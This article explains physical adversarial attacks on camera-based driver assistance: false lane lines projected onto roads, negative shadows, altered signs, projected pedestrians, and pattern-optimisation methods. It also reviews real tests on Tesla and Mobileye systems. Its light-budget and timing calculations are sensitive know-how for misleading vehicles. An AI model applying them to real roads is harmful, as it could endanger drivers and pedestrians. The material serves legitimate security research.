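# Adversarial Light and Markings on the Road: How Physical Changes to a Scene Mislead Camera-Based Driving

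## How does a camera-based car find its lane, and what counts as an attack on the scene?

Many cars on sale today can steer themselves along a marked lane. A front camera films the road, software estimates where the lane lines run, and a controller steers to keep the car between them. Engineers call this automated lane centring. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) lists models from Tesla, Cadillac, Honda, Toyota and Volvo that offer it.

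The software relies on how the road looks, so a person who changes how it looks may be able to change the car's course. A projector can throw a line of light onto the asphalt, sunlight through a gap in a shade can leave a bright strip on it, and a few stickers can alter a road sign. Security researchers have tried such changes in laboratories, in simulators and on real vehicles.

Suppose a straight lane is 3.6 metres wide, with a painted line on each side, and a false line slants forward across it from the left-hand line to the right-hand one. Most drivers would carry straight on. Whether the car does depends on how its software interprets a few hundred bright pixels.

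### Levels of automation and the sensors on board

The harm a misdetected lane can do depends partly on whether a person is watching the road. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving. A Level 1 feature continuously controls either the steering or the speed, and a Level 2 feature controls both. At both levels the driver watches the road and corrects the feature's mistakes. A Level 3 system performs the whole driving task but needs a person to take over on request. A Level 4 system handles its own failures within set conditions, such as one city district, and a Level 5 system would do so wherever a human could drive.

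The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can move between levels during a trip. Lane centring alone is Level 1, and lane centring with adaptive cruise control is Level 2. Automatic emergency braking and lane keeping assistance, which nudges a drifting car back, fall outside the scale because they act only for a moment. All of these are driver-assistance systems (ADAS), software that warns, brakes or steers while a human remains responsible. Under SAE International's definition of supervision, a Level 2 driver who notices the car following a false line must steer back.

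*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes cameras as one of four common sensor types. A camera records colour, brightness and shape, but a single image does not directly measure distance. LiDAR sends out laser pulses and measures how far away each surface is and how strongly it reflects them. Radar measures the range and speed of objects, and ultrasonic sensors cover the space right around the car. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings.

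Some cars also carry an HD map, which gives lane positions to within centimetres or decimetres. To use it, the car must first estimate its own position and heading, which is called localisation. According to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), self-driving cars typically match satellite positioning or camera images against such a map. By contrast, the lane-centring systems on the market find their lanes mainly with the front camera, according to Sato and colleagues. Radar can measure almost nothing from flat paint.

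### From camera frame to steering command

The software first crops the frame to the part that shows the road surface ahead. The false line lies inside this region, so it remains after the crop. A lane detector, the model that estimates lane-line positions from images, then marks points along each line, and a fitting step joins the points into smooth curves. Real lane lines hardly change from one frame to the next, so many detectors carry information forward from earlier frames. This reduces the effect of an error that lasts a single frame, but an error that persists is carried forward too.

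Next comes the path. In the typical design that Sato and colleagues describe, the desired path runs midway between the detected left and right lines:

centre = (left + right) / 2

If the detector mistakes the false line for the left-hand boundary, the computed lane centre shifts to the right. The error is half a metre where the false line is one metre into the lane, and 0.9 metres where it has crossed half the lane. Sato and colleagues calculate that a car leaves a highway lane after drifting 0.735 metres, and a narrower local lane after 0.285 metres. If the detector discards the false line, the computed centre does not shift.

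A controller then calculates how to steer along the path. Older designs often use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which corrects the steering based on the current error, the error accumulated over time and how fast the error is changing. Model predictive control (MPC) instead repeatedly computes the steering that would best follow the path for the next few moments within the car's physical limits.

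The last step, steering, limits how far a single corrupted frame can move the car. On the cars that Sato and colleagues studied, the steering angle could change by at most 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds. Even if one corrupted frame led the controller to request a 90-degree turn, the steering would move only 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrived. At 72 km/h, that would shift the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres.

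A false line therefore has to mislead the detector in frame after frame. By the same figures, a new frame arrives every 50 milliseconds, or about fifty frames in the 2.5 seconds that Sato and colleagues use as an average driver's reaction time. In a simple model of a car at constant speed, the sideways drift grows roughly with the cube of the time the steering angle keeps increasing, so twenty misleading frames in a row move the car sideways far more than twenty times as far as one frame does.

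Each small turn also changes the view. Once the car has drifted right, the camera films road further to the right, and the false line appears at a new place and angle. A closed-loop test includes this feedback by letting the system's output move the car. A detector's errors on a fixed set of photographs cannot show whether the car would recover.

### Pixel masks, curves, anchors and end-to-end models

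Lane detectors differ in the form of their output, which affects how a false line can appear in it. Segmentation models produce a mask by labeling every pixel as lane line or background. They then separate one line from another, as *A Keypoint-based Global Association Network for Lane Detection* (2022) explains, for instance by giving each its own class. A convincing false line would add a diagonal band to the mask, and the result would depend on how the software divides up the pixels where the band touches the real line.

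Other models output the coefficients of a curve, such as a polynomial, instead of a mask. This description is compact, but each coefficient depends on evidence from the whole length of the line, so a short false segment can bend the curve well beyond the segment itself.

Anchor-based models start from reference positions. Some use preset straight lines at many places and angles, and predict how far a real lane line departs from the nearest one. Others fix a set of image rows and predict where each lane line crosses each row. *CLRerNet* (2023) called this row-based form the de facto standard for detection performance. *GFSR* (2026) points out that it allows each line only one sideways position per row. If the painted line and the false line fall in the same slot, the model loses one of them. Preset lines avoid that restriction, but a false line may match one of them as well as real paint does.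 Another family of models detects separate keypoints and groups them into lines, so a grouping error can attach the false line's points to a real lane.

The danger of a false lane line depends more on its slant than on its distance from the real line. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) notes that a car can stay in the centre of its lane even when the detected lines are more than 20 pixels off, as long as they run parallel to the real ones.

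Newer software no longer uses lane lines as an intermediate step. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the hand-coded perception outputs and driving rules of most self-driving systems with end-to-end learning, in which a network learns from human driving to turn images into a driving plan. The paper comes from comma.ai, the company behind openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that researchers often use as a test target because they can run and inspect it. Since 2021 comma.ai has shipped openpilot models that steer without using lane lines. In *openpilot 0.10*, released in 2025, it also removed the last model predictive control from the steering, both in training and on the road.

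In *openpilot 0.11*, a small transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences, drives the car using two seconds of context at five frames per second. The software still estimates lane lines and road edges, but only to draw them on the screen. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version in which an image encoder with 352.9 million parameters processes eight pairs of frames, 0.2 seconds apart, and a network with 16.2 million parameters turns the result into a plan.

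Such a system has no left-hand boundary for the false line to replace, but the line's pixels still reach the encoder, and only an experiment can show whether they change the plan. Much of the attack literature concerns the older design. Sato and colleagues tested openpilot before the 2021 change, and Zhang and colleagues exclude end-to-end driving from their survey. Whether an attack succeeds or fails against an old lane detector is weak evidence about how it would affect a current end-to-end model.

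### Adversarial examples and their origin

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a model err, though a person would usually read it correctly. The formal definition comes from image classification. Let *f* be a classifier and *x* an image with the correct label *y*. An adversarial example *x′* is close to *x* by some measure of distance, but *f(x′) ≠ y*. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label *y\** in advance and looks for an *x′* such that *f(x′) = y\**.

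On a road, "close" no longer has an exact meaning, because a change too faint for people to notice may also be too faint for the camera to record. The false line is plainly visible, but it fits the definition because a driver would not mistake it for the edge of the lane. A phantom is a projected or displayed image without depth that a driving system treats as a real object, sign or lane line. It fits the definition less well, because it may be just a picture of a pedestrian, with no hidden pattern, and it might startle a human driver too.

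Early researchers worked only with digital files, computing small changes to pixel values that raised a model's error. Kurakin and colleagues then printed such images and found that a classifier still misread them through a smartphone camera. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues altered a real object, a stop sign. They searched for one pattern that would work across many photographs taken at different distances, angles and light levels, confined it to the surface of the sign, and shaped it to resemble graffiti. The classifier read one of their altered stop signs as a 45 mph speed limit sign. When they put black and white stickers on the sign, the classifier returned the label they had chosen in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

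The result became famous, but the study did not test a full driving system or whether a car would brake. The group had built the classifiers itself, and each received an image already cropped to the sign. Within months, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that standard detectors of the time, which have to find the sign in a full scene, withstood the attack. Eykholt and colleagues replied that detectors were outside the scope of their study, and they later extended the method to YOLO, a widely used detector. Attacking lane centring is a different problem because the attack has to change the shape of a curve, rather than a label, and keep doing so while the car moves.

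### Threat models

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and a success rate means little without one. In Sato and colleagues' work on printed road patches, the attacker aims to push a car out of its lane before an attentive driver could react. The attacker can change only the road surface, and the victim drives at the speed limit with no vehicle close ahead. The attacker can also study an identical lane-centring system in full, which makes this a white-box attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the model's internals. The researchers justify this assumption by pointing out that anyone can buy or rent the same car and that openpilot's code is public.

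In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing specific about the victim's software. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) studies such an attack using negative shadows, which are bright strips inside a shaded area that resemble lane lines. The researchers tuned the strips on three publicly known models and then tried them on other systems, so the method relies on a weakness that several detectors share. Black-box results are a better guide to what an ordinary attacker might manage against an unfamiliar car, while white-box results better show how severe an attack could be.

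### Scene, software or sensor

In a scene attack, the camera works properly. The false line is on the road, and any similar camera in the same place would record it. Digital tampering does not change the road. Gupta and Passerone define it broadly, including the poisoning of training data, changes to the model's logic and the interception of data as it moves through the system. Direct attacks on a sensor corrupt its measurements. Carefully timed laser pulses put false points into a LiDAR scan, forged satellite signals shift a car's estimated position, and sound waves can shake a camera enough to distort its image.

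Some attacks are not clearly attacks on the scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker on the camera, which counts as a sensor attack because it leaves every object in the scene untouched. A flickering lamp aimed at a road sign is harder to classify. Its light falls on the sign, but the stripes that mislead the software arise only in the camera, which reads out its image line by line. Surveys also classify attacks differently. Zhang and colleagues group printed patches, projected images and lasers together as camera attacks, so a count of "sensor attacks" may include many that left the sensor untouched.

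A scene attack can use light, shadow, or paint and print. The table sorts reported cases by their effect on the software, which is separate from the means used.

| Effect | What the software gets wrong | Reported case | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent | It reports something that is not there | A pedestrian on an electronic display | Gupta and Passerone |
| Hide | It misses something that is there | A printed pattern on a car's bonnet keeps a detector from finding the car | Gupta and Passerone |
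| Move | It puts a real thing in the wrong place | A dirt-like pattern on the road shifts the detected lane | Sato and colleagues |
| Relabel | It finds the thing but misnames it | Reflected sunlight turns a 30 km/h sign into an 80 km/h sign | Gupta and Passerone |

One attack can have different effects at different stages of the chain. The slanting line adds a false lane marking. If the detector then drops the painted line on the left, the attack has also hidden that line, and the whole lane has shifted in the path planner's input.

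The method used to make a false lane line determines when the line can appear and whether it leaves evidence. Projected light shows up best on a dark road and disappears when the beam is turned off. A negative shadow needs the sun at a suitable height. Paint and stickers work in daylight and, under headlights, at night, but they stay on the road as evidence, and applying them without permission is illegal.

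## How does light on a road come to look like paint or an object?

A lane detector can pick out painted lines because paint reflects more of the light that falls on it than asphalt does. But a camera pixel measures only how much light reaches it from one patch of road. Pale paint in dim light and dark asphalt in strong light can produce the same pixel value, which is why a projected line or a strip of sunlight can look like paint.

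### From light to pixel values

For a matt surface, a simple equation describes how bright a patch looks:

brightness = R × (A + P)

*R* is the reflectance, the share of incoming light that the surface sends back. *A* is the ambient light from the sky, street lamps and headlights, and *P* is the light from a projector. An attacker with a projector controls only *P*, which cannot fall below zero, so projected light can brighten a surface but never darken it (Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues, 2025, *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*). A projector therefore cannot black out a white line, and at most can brighten the asphalt on either side until the line no longer stands out.

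The camera then turns brightness into a number:

pixel value = clip((k × brightness)^(1/γ) + noise)

The factor *k* is the exposure. It multiplies the whole image equally, so the ratio between line and asphalt stays the same, but it determines which parts reach the upper limit and are clipped to the same white. Most cameras set exposure automatically. When Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *SLAP*, brightened a room in steps, their camera cut its exposure time from 33 to 9 milliseconds. Man, Li and Gerdes, in *GhostImage*, exploited this adjustment by shining a projector into the lens. The camera lowered its exposure, which darkened the real scene and made the injected pattern more prominent.

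The exponent compresses bright values. With γ at 2.2, a common setting, a line that sends out five times as much light as the asphalt gets a pixel value only about 2.1 times as high. Noise matters most in the dark, when the camera raises its sensitivity and pixel values flicker from frame to frame even in a still scene.

Colour complicates the picture. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, write the captured image as

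g = V · M(f) + b

Here *f* is the pattern sent to the projector and *M* is the projector's uneven response to it. *V* holds a small matrix for each pixel that describes how the surface and the camera mix red, green and blue, and *b* is the background light's contribution. Projected colours show up well on rough fabric. An attacker can change the appearance of a glossy apple or a bright red shirt only slightly, because the reflections or the red channel are already near the camera's limit. Grey asphalt has little colour of its own, so white light on it should look roughly white, as a false lane line must.

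### How much light a false line needs

Suppose that asphalt reflects 10% of the light and road paint 50%. These are round numbers chosen for illustration. A projected line matches real paint when

0.1 × (A + P) = 0.5 × A, so P = 4 × A

The projector must put four times the ambient light onto each line. Two lines, each 20 metres long and 12 centimetres wide, cover 4.8 square metres. A lumen is a unit of total visible light, and one lux is one lumen per square metre. Multiplying the required lux by 4.8 therefore gives the lumens that must reach the two lines.

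| Ambient light | Rough condition | Light needed on the two lines |
|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | Lit street at night | 190 lumens |
| 40 lux | Sunrise or sunset under cloud | 770 lumens |
| 400 lux | Sunrise or sunset, clear sky | 7,700 lumens |
| 10,000 lux | Daytime, no direct sun | 190,000 lumens |
| 18,000 lux | Sunny day | 350,000 lumens |

The light levels for sunrise, sunset and a sunny day come from Lovisotto and colleagues, who also give the output of common office projectors as 2,000 to 3,000 lumens and that of the most powerful projectors as tens of thousands. Projecting the two lines on a lit street takes less than a tenth of an office projector's output, but in daylight it takes several times what the most powerful projectors emit.

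The calculation leaves out several things, most of which make the attacker's task harder. First, many projectors form the dark parts of an image by blocking light, so most of their output is lost in the dark area between the lines. In a lane 3.6 metres wide, the lines fill only a fifteenth of the 72-square-metre rectangle that contains them. A projector that covers the whole rectangle would need about 2,900 lumens at 10 lux instead of 190.

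Headlights add to the ambient light, and dipped beams point at the stretch of road where the false line lies. Lovisotto and colleagues found that a car's headlights made no noticeable difference to their projection, but they were projecting onto a raised stop sign from two metres away, at about 800 lux. Headlights also brighten real paint more than a line projected onto bare asphalt, because road markings often contain glass beads that reflect the beam back towards the car. At night, these markings look much brighter than a reflectance of 50% suggests.

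The amount of light that reaches the camera also depends on viewing angle. The equation treats asphalt as scattering light evenly in all directions, but a camera 1.4 metres above the road sees a point 20 metres ahead at an angle of only four degrees to the surface. A wet road behaves partly like a mirror, so most of the projected light may bounce away from the camera.

The calculation is too strict in one respect, because a detector may accept a line fainter than paint. The reflectance cancels out, so the ratio between a projected line and the road beside it is (A + P) / A. A projector that only doubles the light on the line gives a ratio of two to one, or about 1.4 to one in pixel values. Whether that is enough depends on the detector.

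Experiments support the general trend that projections mislead cameras more easily in dim light. In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) projected speed limit signs for a car fitted with Mobileye, a commercial driver-assistance camera, and made 20 drives in every hour of the day. The camera recognised the signs at all hours, but most reliably in the evening and at night. The daytime successes do not carry over to lane lines, because the researchers projected a small image onto a white screen, which reflects several times as much light as asphalt. In Lovisotto and colleagues' tests on a stop sign, the attack fooled one classifier in 99.96% of frames at 120 lux but only 12.79% at 600 lux.

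A negative shadow can work at midday, when a projected line would be invisible, because the attacker uses sunlight instead of having to outshine it. Suppose the open road receives 18,000 lux and a shaded patch receives 3,600. A gap in the shade then makes a strip five times as bright as its surroundings, the same ratio as between paint and asphalt in the example. A projector would need about 69,000 lumens to add that much light to the two lines.

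### Perspective on flat ground

Brightness alone does not make a lane line or a pedestrian. The shape must also look right from the car. Man and colleagues describe a camera by a matrix *M* with three rows and four columns, which turns a point in space into a position in the image:

(u, v, w) = M · (X, Y, Z, 1), and the pixel lies at (u/w, v/w)

On flat ground the height *Z* is zero, so one column of the matrix drops out and a three-by-three matrix *H* remains:

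(u, v, w) = H · (X, Y, 1)

This mapping from one plane to another is a homography. For a level camera at height *h* with focal length *f*, a point at distance *D* ahead and *X* to the side appears at

sideways position = f × X / D

distance below the horizon = f × h / D

A homography keeps straight lines straight. A false lane line also lies flat on the road, as real paint does, so it has the correct perspective from every position of the car.

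A picture of a pedestrian on the road has to look upright to the camera. If the camera is 1.4 metres above the ground and the figure should appear 0.7 metres tall and 10 metres ahead, the line of sight over its head meets the road at 10 × 1.4 / (1.4 − 0.7) = 20 metres. The picture must cover the 10 metres of road beyond the figure's feet, and its head must be twice as wide as a real one. A figure 1.05 metres tall at the same distance would need 30 metres of road. A figure as tall as the camera or taller is impossible, because the line of sight over its head never reaches the ground. A picture on level road therefore can't exactly imitate an adult seen from an ordinary car.

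The illusion also weakens as the car moves, because the figure changes shape in ways a real object would not. After the car has driven five metres towards the 0.7-metre figure, the feet are five metres away and the top of the head is 15. The figure now appears 0.93 metres tall, and its head looks only two-thirds as wide as it should relative to its feet. From the original distance but one metre to the side, the figure would seem to lean by about 35 degrees. A picture on a wall, a screen or a road sign is already upright and needs much less distortion, although it still lacks depth.

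### Plain pictures and computed patterns

A projected pedestrian may fool a detector even if its height is implausible or its shape changes, because the detector does not necessarily check for either. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, in *Phantom of the ADAS*, report that a Tesla braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road. They stress that an attacker can use phantoms without knowing the target model or searching at length for a pattern that it will misread.

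A phantom works because it has the same outline and edges as the real thing. In *MobilBye*, Nassi and colleagues found that the Mobileye camera accepted speed limit signs in the wrong colours, even in black and white, but rejected all seven wrong shapes they tried. A plain picture can therefore lose some brightness or colour on its way to the camera and still work. The same should hold for a false lane line, which has very little detail.

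A computed pattern instead makes a model misread an object that is really there, often through blotches of colour that mean nothing to a person. The attacker optimises the pattern, adjusting it step by step to raise the model's error. The result may depend on small differences between pixels, which the projector, the surface and the camera can all distort. When Gnanasambandam and colleagues projected an uncorrected pattern computed for a digital image, the classifier's answer did not change. After they corrected the pattern for the measured values of *V*, *M* and *b*, a classifier read a real metal stop sign as a 30 speed limit sign.

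The corrected pattern must be strong enough both to survive the optics and to change the classifier's answer, and the researchers conclude that nobody can make such an attack unnoticeable. They also found that some objects' surfaces allow too small a range of colours for any pattern to work.

### Expectation over transformation

Like the stickers on Eykholt and colleagues' stop sign, a computed pattern must also work across changes in distance, angle and lighting. The usual method is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Instead of fooling the model on one image, it searches for the pattern that does best on average over many versions of that image:

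maximise over x′: E[ log P(y\* | t(x′)) − λ × d(t(x′), t(x)) ], with t drawn from T

*T* is the range of conditions the attacker expects, and each *t* is one of them, such as a rotation of ten degrees in dim light. The first term rewards a high probability for the chosen wrong label *y\**. The second term penalises visible differences from the original *x*, weighted by λ. *E* is the average over all the conditions. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so at each step the program draws a random batch of conditions and adjusts the pattern slightly in the direction that improves its results on them. For a projector, *t* must also include the path of the light from the projector to the camera.

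Athalye and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 flat images, each under 1,000 random conditions, and the classifier gave the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time. It did so 83.4% of the time for rendered three-dimensional objects. They then 3D-printed a toy turtle with a computed colour pattern on its shell. In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice. It labelled a printed baseball as an espresso, the intended wrong answer, 59 times.

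A wider range of conditions generally requires a stronger pattern. The average change per pixel was about a hundred times larger for the rendered objects than for the flat images. The method is also not guaranteed to work under conditions outside *T*, such as on a wet surface when the attacker has simulated only dry ones. It optimises an average, whereas misleading a moving car requires a long run of bad frames. A success rate over random photographs does not measure whether the errors are consecutive.

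### Measured feedback and simulated views

Expectation over transformation requires a model of what the camera will see, and errors in that model weaken the attack. Kusakabe and colleagues avoided using such a model. Their program projected patterns onto the real scene, photographed and scored the results, and used the scores to choose the next patterns. With about 30 patterns per round and 800 to 1,700 rounds, each search took roughly 24,000 to 54,000 photographs. The attack made part of an object disappear from the depth map produced by a network that estimates depth from a single image. A pattern they had designed in simulation did clearly worse on the real scene than the simulation predicted.

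Measured feedback captures reflections, noise and lens faults that a simulation might miss. But it fits the pattern to one scene under one set of conditions, and the scene has to stay still for thousands of trials. Kusakabe and colleagues used a one-twelfth-scale indoor model and describe their patterns as substantial and perceptible.

In *VIPA*, Han, Deng and Huang (2026) returned to simulation but built it from measurements. They photographed an object from 18 viewpoints under several projected patterns. They then fitted a three-dimensional model of the scene to these images, using many small, soft-edged discs, each with its own colour and roughness. The simulation also includes the projector's response, the ambient light, and the camera's gamma and clipping, so it can predict how any new pattern will look from any of the viewpoints.

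The attack then searches for one pattern that works in all 18 views. At each of 30 steps, the program renders the views, passes them to three image classifiers and averages the error over the views. The program strengthens the attack if the pattern does not yet fool the classifiers with enough confidence or is still faint enough to allow a stronger change. Otherwise it makes the pattern less visible. This method is expectation over transformation with fixed simulated camera positions instead of random ones.

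On three indoor scenes, patterns optimised for a single view caused a wrong label in 50.7% of trials from new viewpoints, while patterns optimised for 18 views did so in 90.9%. When the attack had to produce one particular wrong label, optimising for 18 views instead of one raised the success rate from 10.2% to 51.5%. The patterns became slightly more visible as the number of views grew, in line with what Athalye and colleagues had observed.

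An earlier method, *CAPAA* (2025), also attacks several classifiers at once and is described as robust to changes in camera position. Han, Deng and Huang dispute that it is truly view-invariant. In their comparison on five other scenes, *CAPAA* caused a wrong label in 56.9% of trials from new viewpoints, and *VIPA* did so in 74.9%. *VIPA*'s rate on these scenes was 16 points below the 90.9% it reached on the other set. That difference is almost as large as its 18-point lead over *CAPAA*, which suggests that the choice of object matters about as much as the choice of method.

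None of this shows that such a pattern would work on a road. *VIPA* works less well on dark surfaces such as asphalt, which absorb much of the projected light. It also assumes that the object stays still, and even a slight movement can spoil the alignment. In the one scene for which the paper lists camera positions, the test views were all taken between 0.63 and 0.75 metres from the object. As a car approaches a sign from 50 metres to 10, a pattern on the sign grows fivefold in the camera image.

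## What happened when false lanes and people were projected in front of real cars?

The best-known tests of projected light on real cars used plain pictures instead of computed patterns. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel projected images of a pedestrian, road signs and lane lines in front of cars with commercial driver-assistance systems, and later hid a stop sign in a video advertisement. They tested Autopilot, a Level 2 system, in a Tesla Model X, and the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on camera with a small display, in a Renault Captur. The Mobileye unit is a Level 0 system and only warns the driver.

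The group's publications have similar titles but report different things. *MobilBye*, from June 2019, covers only the Mobileye camera. The preprint *Phantom of the ADAS: Phantom Attacks on Driver-Assistance Systems* (Nassi, Nassi and colleagues, January 2020) added the Tesla. The group's November 2020 paper at CCS, a computer security conference, has almost the same title as the preprint but concentrates on split-second phantoms, which a human driver is likely to miss.

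Two short workshop papers followed in February 2021. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector* (Nassi, Nassi and colleagues) revised the 2019 study, and *Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues) described the advertisement test on the Tesla. Nassi and colleagues' project page also lists an article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*.

| Publication | System | Reported reaction |
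|---|---|---|
| *MobilBye*, 2019, and its 2021 revision | Mobileye 630 PRO | Displays false speed limits |
| Preprint, January 2020 | Mobileye 630 PRO, Tesla HW2.5 | Displays false signs; brakes; steers into the oncoming lane |
| CCS paper, November 2020 | Mobileye 630 PRO, Tesla HW2.5 and HW3 | Displays false signs; brakes for a projected pedestrian; stops for a sign in an advertisement |
| *Demo*, February 2021 | Tesla Model X | Stops for a sign in an advertisement |

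HW2.5 and HW3 are successive generations of the hardware that runs Autopilot.

### The false lane lines

In the lane test, the researchers projected lines that veered towards the other side of the road, according to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images*. The Tesla followed them. Nassi and colleagues wrote on their project page in January 2020 that it crossed the yellow line into the oncoming lane. The driver then braked and took control, according to *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot*, an Ars Technica article that Ben-Gurion University republished.

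This is the closest real-car counterpart to the slanting line in the 3.6-metre lane. The car crossed a real yellow line to follow the projected ones, so the false lines affected a commercial system's steering.

The published descriptions don't show how reliably this happens. The preprint's abstract, the project page and the press reports don't give the car's speed, the number of runs or how far the car went past the line. If the lane was narrow, the car could have crossed the line without swerving much.

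Accounts also differ on who or what held the projector. According to the university's press release, published by SciTechDaily as *Autonomous Vehicles Fooled by Phantom Images Projected From Drone* (2020), a drone projected the false lanes. Ars Technica reports that a human assistant held the projector in the Model X tests because of local drone laws. The researchers give the same reason for not using a drone in the pedestrian test.

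The handheld version is more likely. The preprint's abstract describes a drone as something an attacker could use, and the press release may describe that proposal as if it had been tested. The difference matters because a false lane has to stay in place for dozens of camera frames, which is harder to do from a hovering drone than from the roadside.

Ars Technica also reports that one of the team's projectors was rated at only 100 lumens. By the earlier calculation, two 20-metre lines on a lit street need about 190 lumens to match real paint. If that projector made the false lanes, they were probably shorter than 20 metres, fainter than paint or on a darker road.

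The lane result is much less prominent in the group's later work. In January 2020, Nassi and colleagues defined a phantom as an obstacle, a lane or a road sign. The current project page gives pedestrians, vehicles and signs as examples, but not lanes, and the CCS paper's abstract does not mention projected lanes. The group has not withdrawn the result and still lists the preprint among its publications. It may have left lanes out because the CCS paper is about split-second phantoms, and a lane phantom has to last long enough to move the car.

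Nassi and colleagues do not appear to have tried false lanes on a second system either. In their 2021 paper on the Mobileye camera, they suggested testing its lane detection with a projected lane as future work.

### The projected pedestrian

The pedestrian test is better documented. The researchers got permission to close a road, set the Tesla's cruise control to 18 miles per hour (29 km/h) and drove towards a figure projected onto the asphalt. The car showed a pedestrian on its dashboard and braked automatically to 14 miles per hour (23 km/h). In a separate demonstration, it mistook a projected car for a real one.

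Ben Nassi, who led the work, told Threatpost that the team was projecting from the side of the road, so they distorted the figure to look upright to the car's camera. They also brightened it because a road reflects light poorly.

Slowing from 18 to 14 miles per hour removes about 40% of a car's kinetic energy but is far from an emergency stop. The published accounts do not explain why the car did not brake harder. The projected figure may have lost its human shape as the car came closer, or the car may have slowed further after the second speed reading.

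Some press coverage made the result sound stronger than what the researchers reported. A Wired article that Ben-Gurion University republished, *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, describes a Tesla stopping for a pedestrian that appeared for a fraction of a second. The researchers' figures show a car slowing down, and the researchers treat the pedestrian as an ordinary phantom, separate from the split-second tests.

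### False speed limits on the Mobileye display

The Mobileye tests produced more measurements, although the worst outcome was a wrong number on a display. The researchers varied the colour, shape and lighting of the signs, and also their size and duration while driving towards a white screen at about 25 km/h. The camera never detected signs less than 16 centimetres across, and it detected larger ones from roughly 5 to 16 metres away. It detected signs that lasted 100 milliseconds but missed shorter ones, and Nassi and colleagues suggest this was probably because of the camera's frame rate.

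Nassi and colleagues also projected 21 speed limits, most of which no real sign would carry. The camera ignored 15, read a 5 correctly, and misread the other five as familiar limits: 69 as 60, 71 as 70, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. The first digit stayed the same each time, which suggests that the camera matches a sign to the most similar pattern it can recognize. They conclude that the system classifies such signs as similar real ones instead of ignoring them, but their results support a narrower claim because the camera ignored most of the signs.

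In the final test, a drone carried the projector and cast a speed limit sign onto a building as the Renault drove past. The Mobileye unit displayed 90 km/h on a city road with a limit of 30. In 2019 the researchers described such an attack as "effectively remote controlling a targeted car". The 2021 version replaces that phrase with a claim about false warnings, which is more accurate because the unit does not control the car. The false sign could affect the car only if the driver believed the display and sped up.

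Printed images, not just projected ones, can fool camera-based driving systems. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes a printed advertisement containing a traffic sign that the Mobileye 630 PRO accepted as real. The same paper shows Tesla systems mistaking a Burger King sign for a stop sign and the moon for a yellow traffic light, so such errors also happen without an attacker.

### How long a phantom has to last

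To find out how briefly a stop sign could appear and still be detected, the researchers made 24 videos and projected them onto a white screen two metres in front of the Tesla. The projector showed 24 frames a second. The sign appeared for one frame of each second (about 41 milliseconds) in the first video, two frames in the second, and so on up to the full second. It started one frame later each time, so the result would not depend on when in the second it appeared.

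The Tesla recognised every sign that lasted longer than ten frames (416 milliseconds). Longer signs had fewer trials because they could start at fewer points within a second. A one-frame sign could start at 24 points, an eleven-frame sign at 14 and a 24-frame sign at only one. If each video played once, the signs longer than ten frames appeared only 105 times in total, so the true detection rate could be as low as about 97%. In every trial, the car faced a single screen so close that it can hardly have been moving, so the experiment measured recognition and not braking.

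The team then tested a moving car, using a 42-inch television in the middle of a road on their campus to stand in for a digital billboard. The television played a McDonald's advertisement with a stop sign in the upper left corner for half a second. The Tesla, which had the newer HW3 hardware, approached with Autopilot engaged, identified the sign and stopped in the middle of the road. This was a stronger reaction than the one to the pedestrian.

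The published figures for the length of the phantom conflict:

| Duration | System | What the figure describes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | Mobileye | Shortest projected sign that worked | Nassi and colleagues, *MobilBye* |
| 125 ms | Mobileye | Sign long enough to fool the device | Wired article |
| 125 ms | Tesla | Stop sign in the advertisement | Nassi and colleagues, project page |
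| 420 ms | Tesla | Sign long enough to fool the car reliably | Wired article |
| 500 ms | Tesla | Stop sign in the advertisement | Nassi and colleagues, *Demo* |

The project page most likely gave the Mobileye device's figure of 125 milliseconds for the Tesla by mistake. The Wired article attributes that figure to Mobileye, not Tesla. So does Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”*, a report on a talk the researchers gave in 2021, which puts the thresholds at about 125 milliseconds for Mobileye and 400 for Tesla. *Demo* describes the Tesla test in detail and uses 500 milliseconds throughout.

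A Tesla might still have stopped for a 125-millisecond sign, because recognition below 416 milliseconds was unreliable but not necessarily absent. The 500-millisecond figure is also slightly odd, because *Demo* describes the sign as filling nine consecutive frames, which last half a second only at 18 frames per second. At the more usual 24 frames per second, they would last 375 milliseconds.

A driver is more likely to notice a phantom sign that stays for half a second than one that lasts an eighth of a second. According to the Wired article, the researchers tried to compensate with an algorithm that placed the sign in the part of the picture least likely to attract attention.

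### What Mobileye and Tesla replied

The researchers were in contact with both companies from May to October 2019 and later shared the replies with Threatpost. By their account, Mobileye found ["no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw, and nothing of interest"]. Mobileye's view was that the camera had seen an image of a street sign, and that this was reason enough to accept it.

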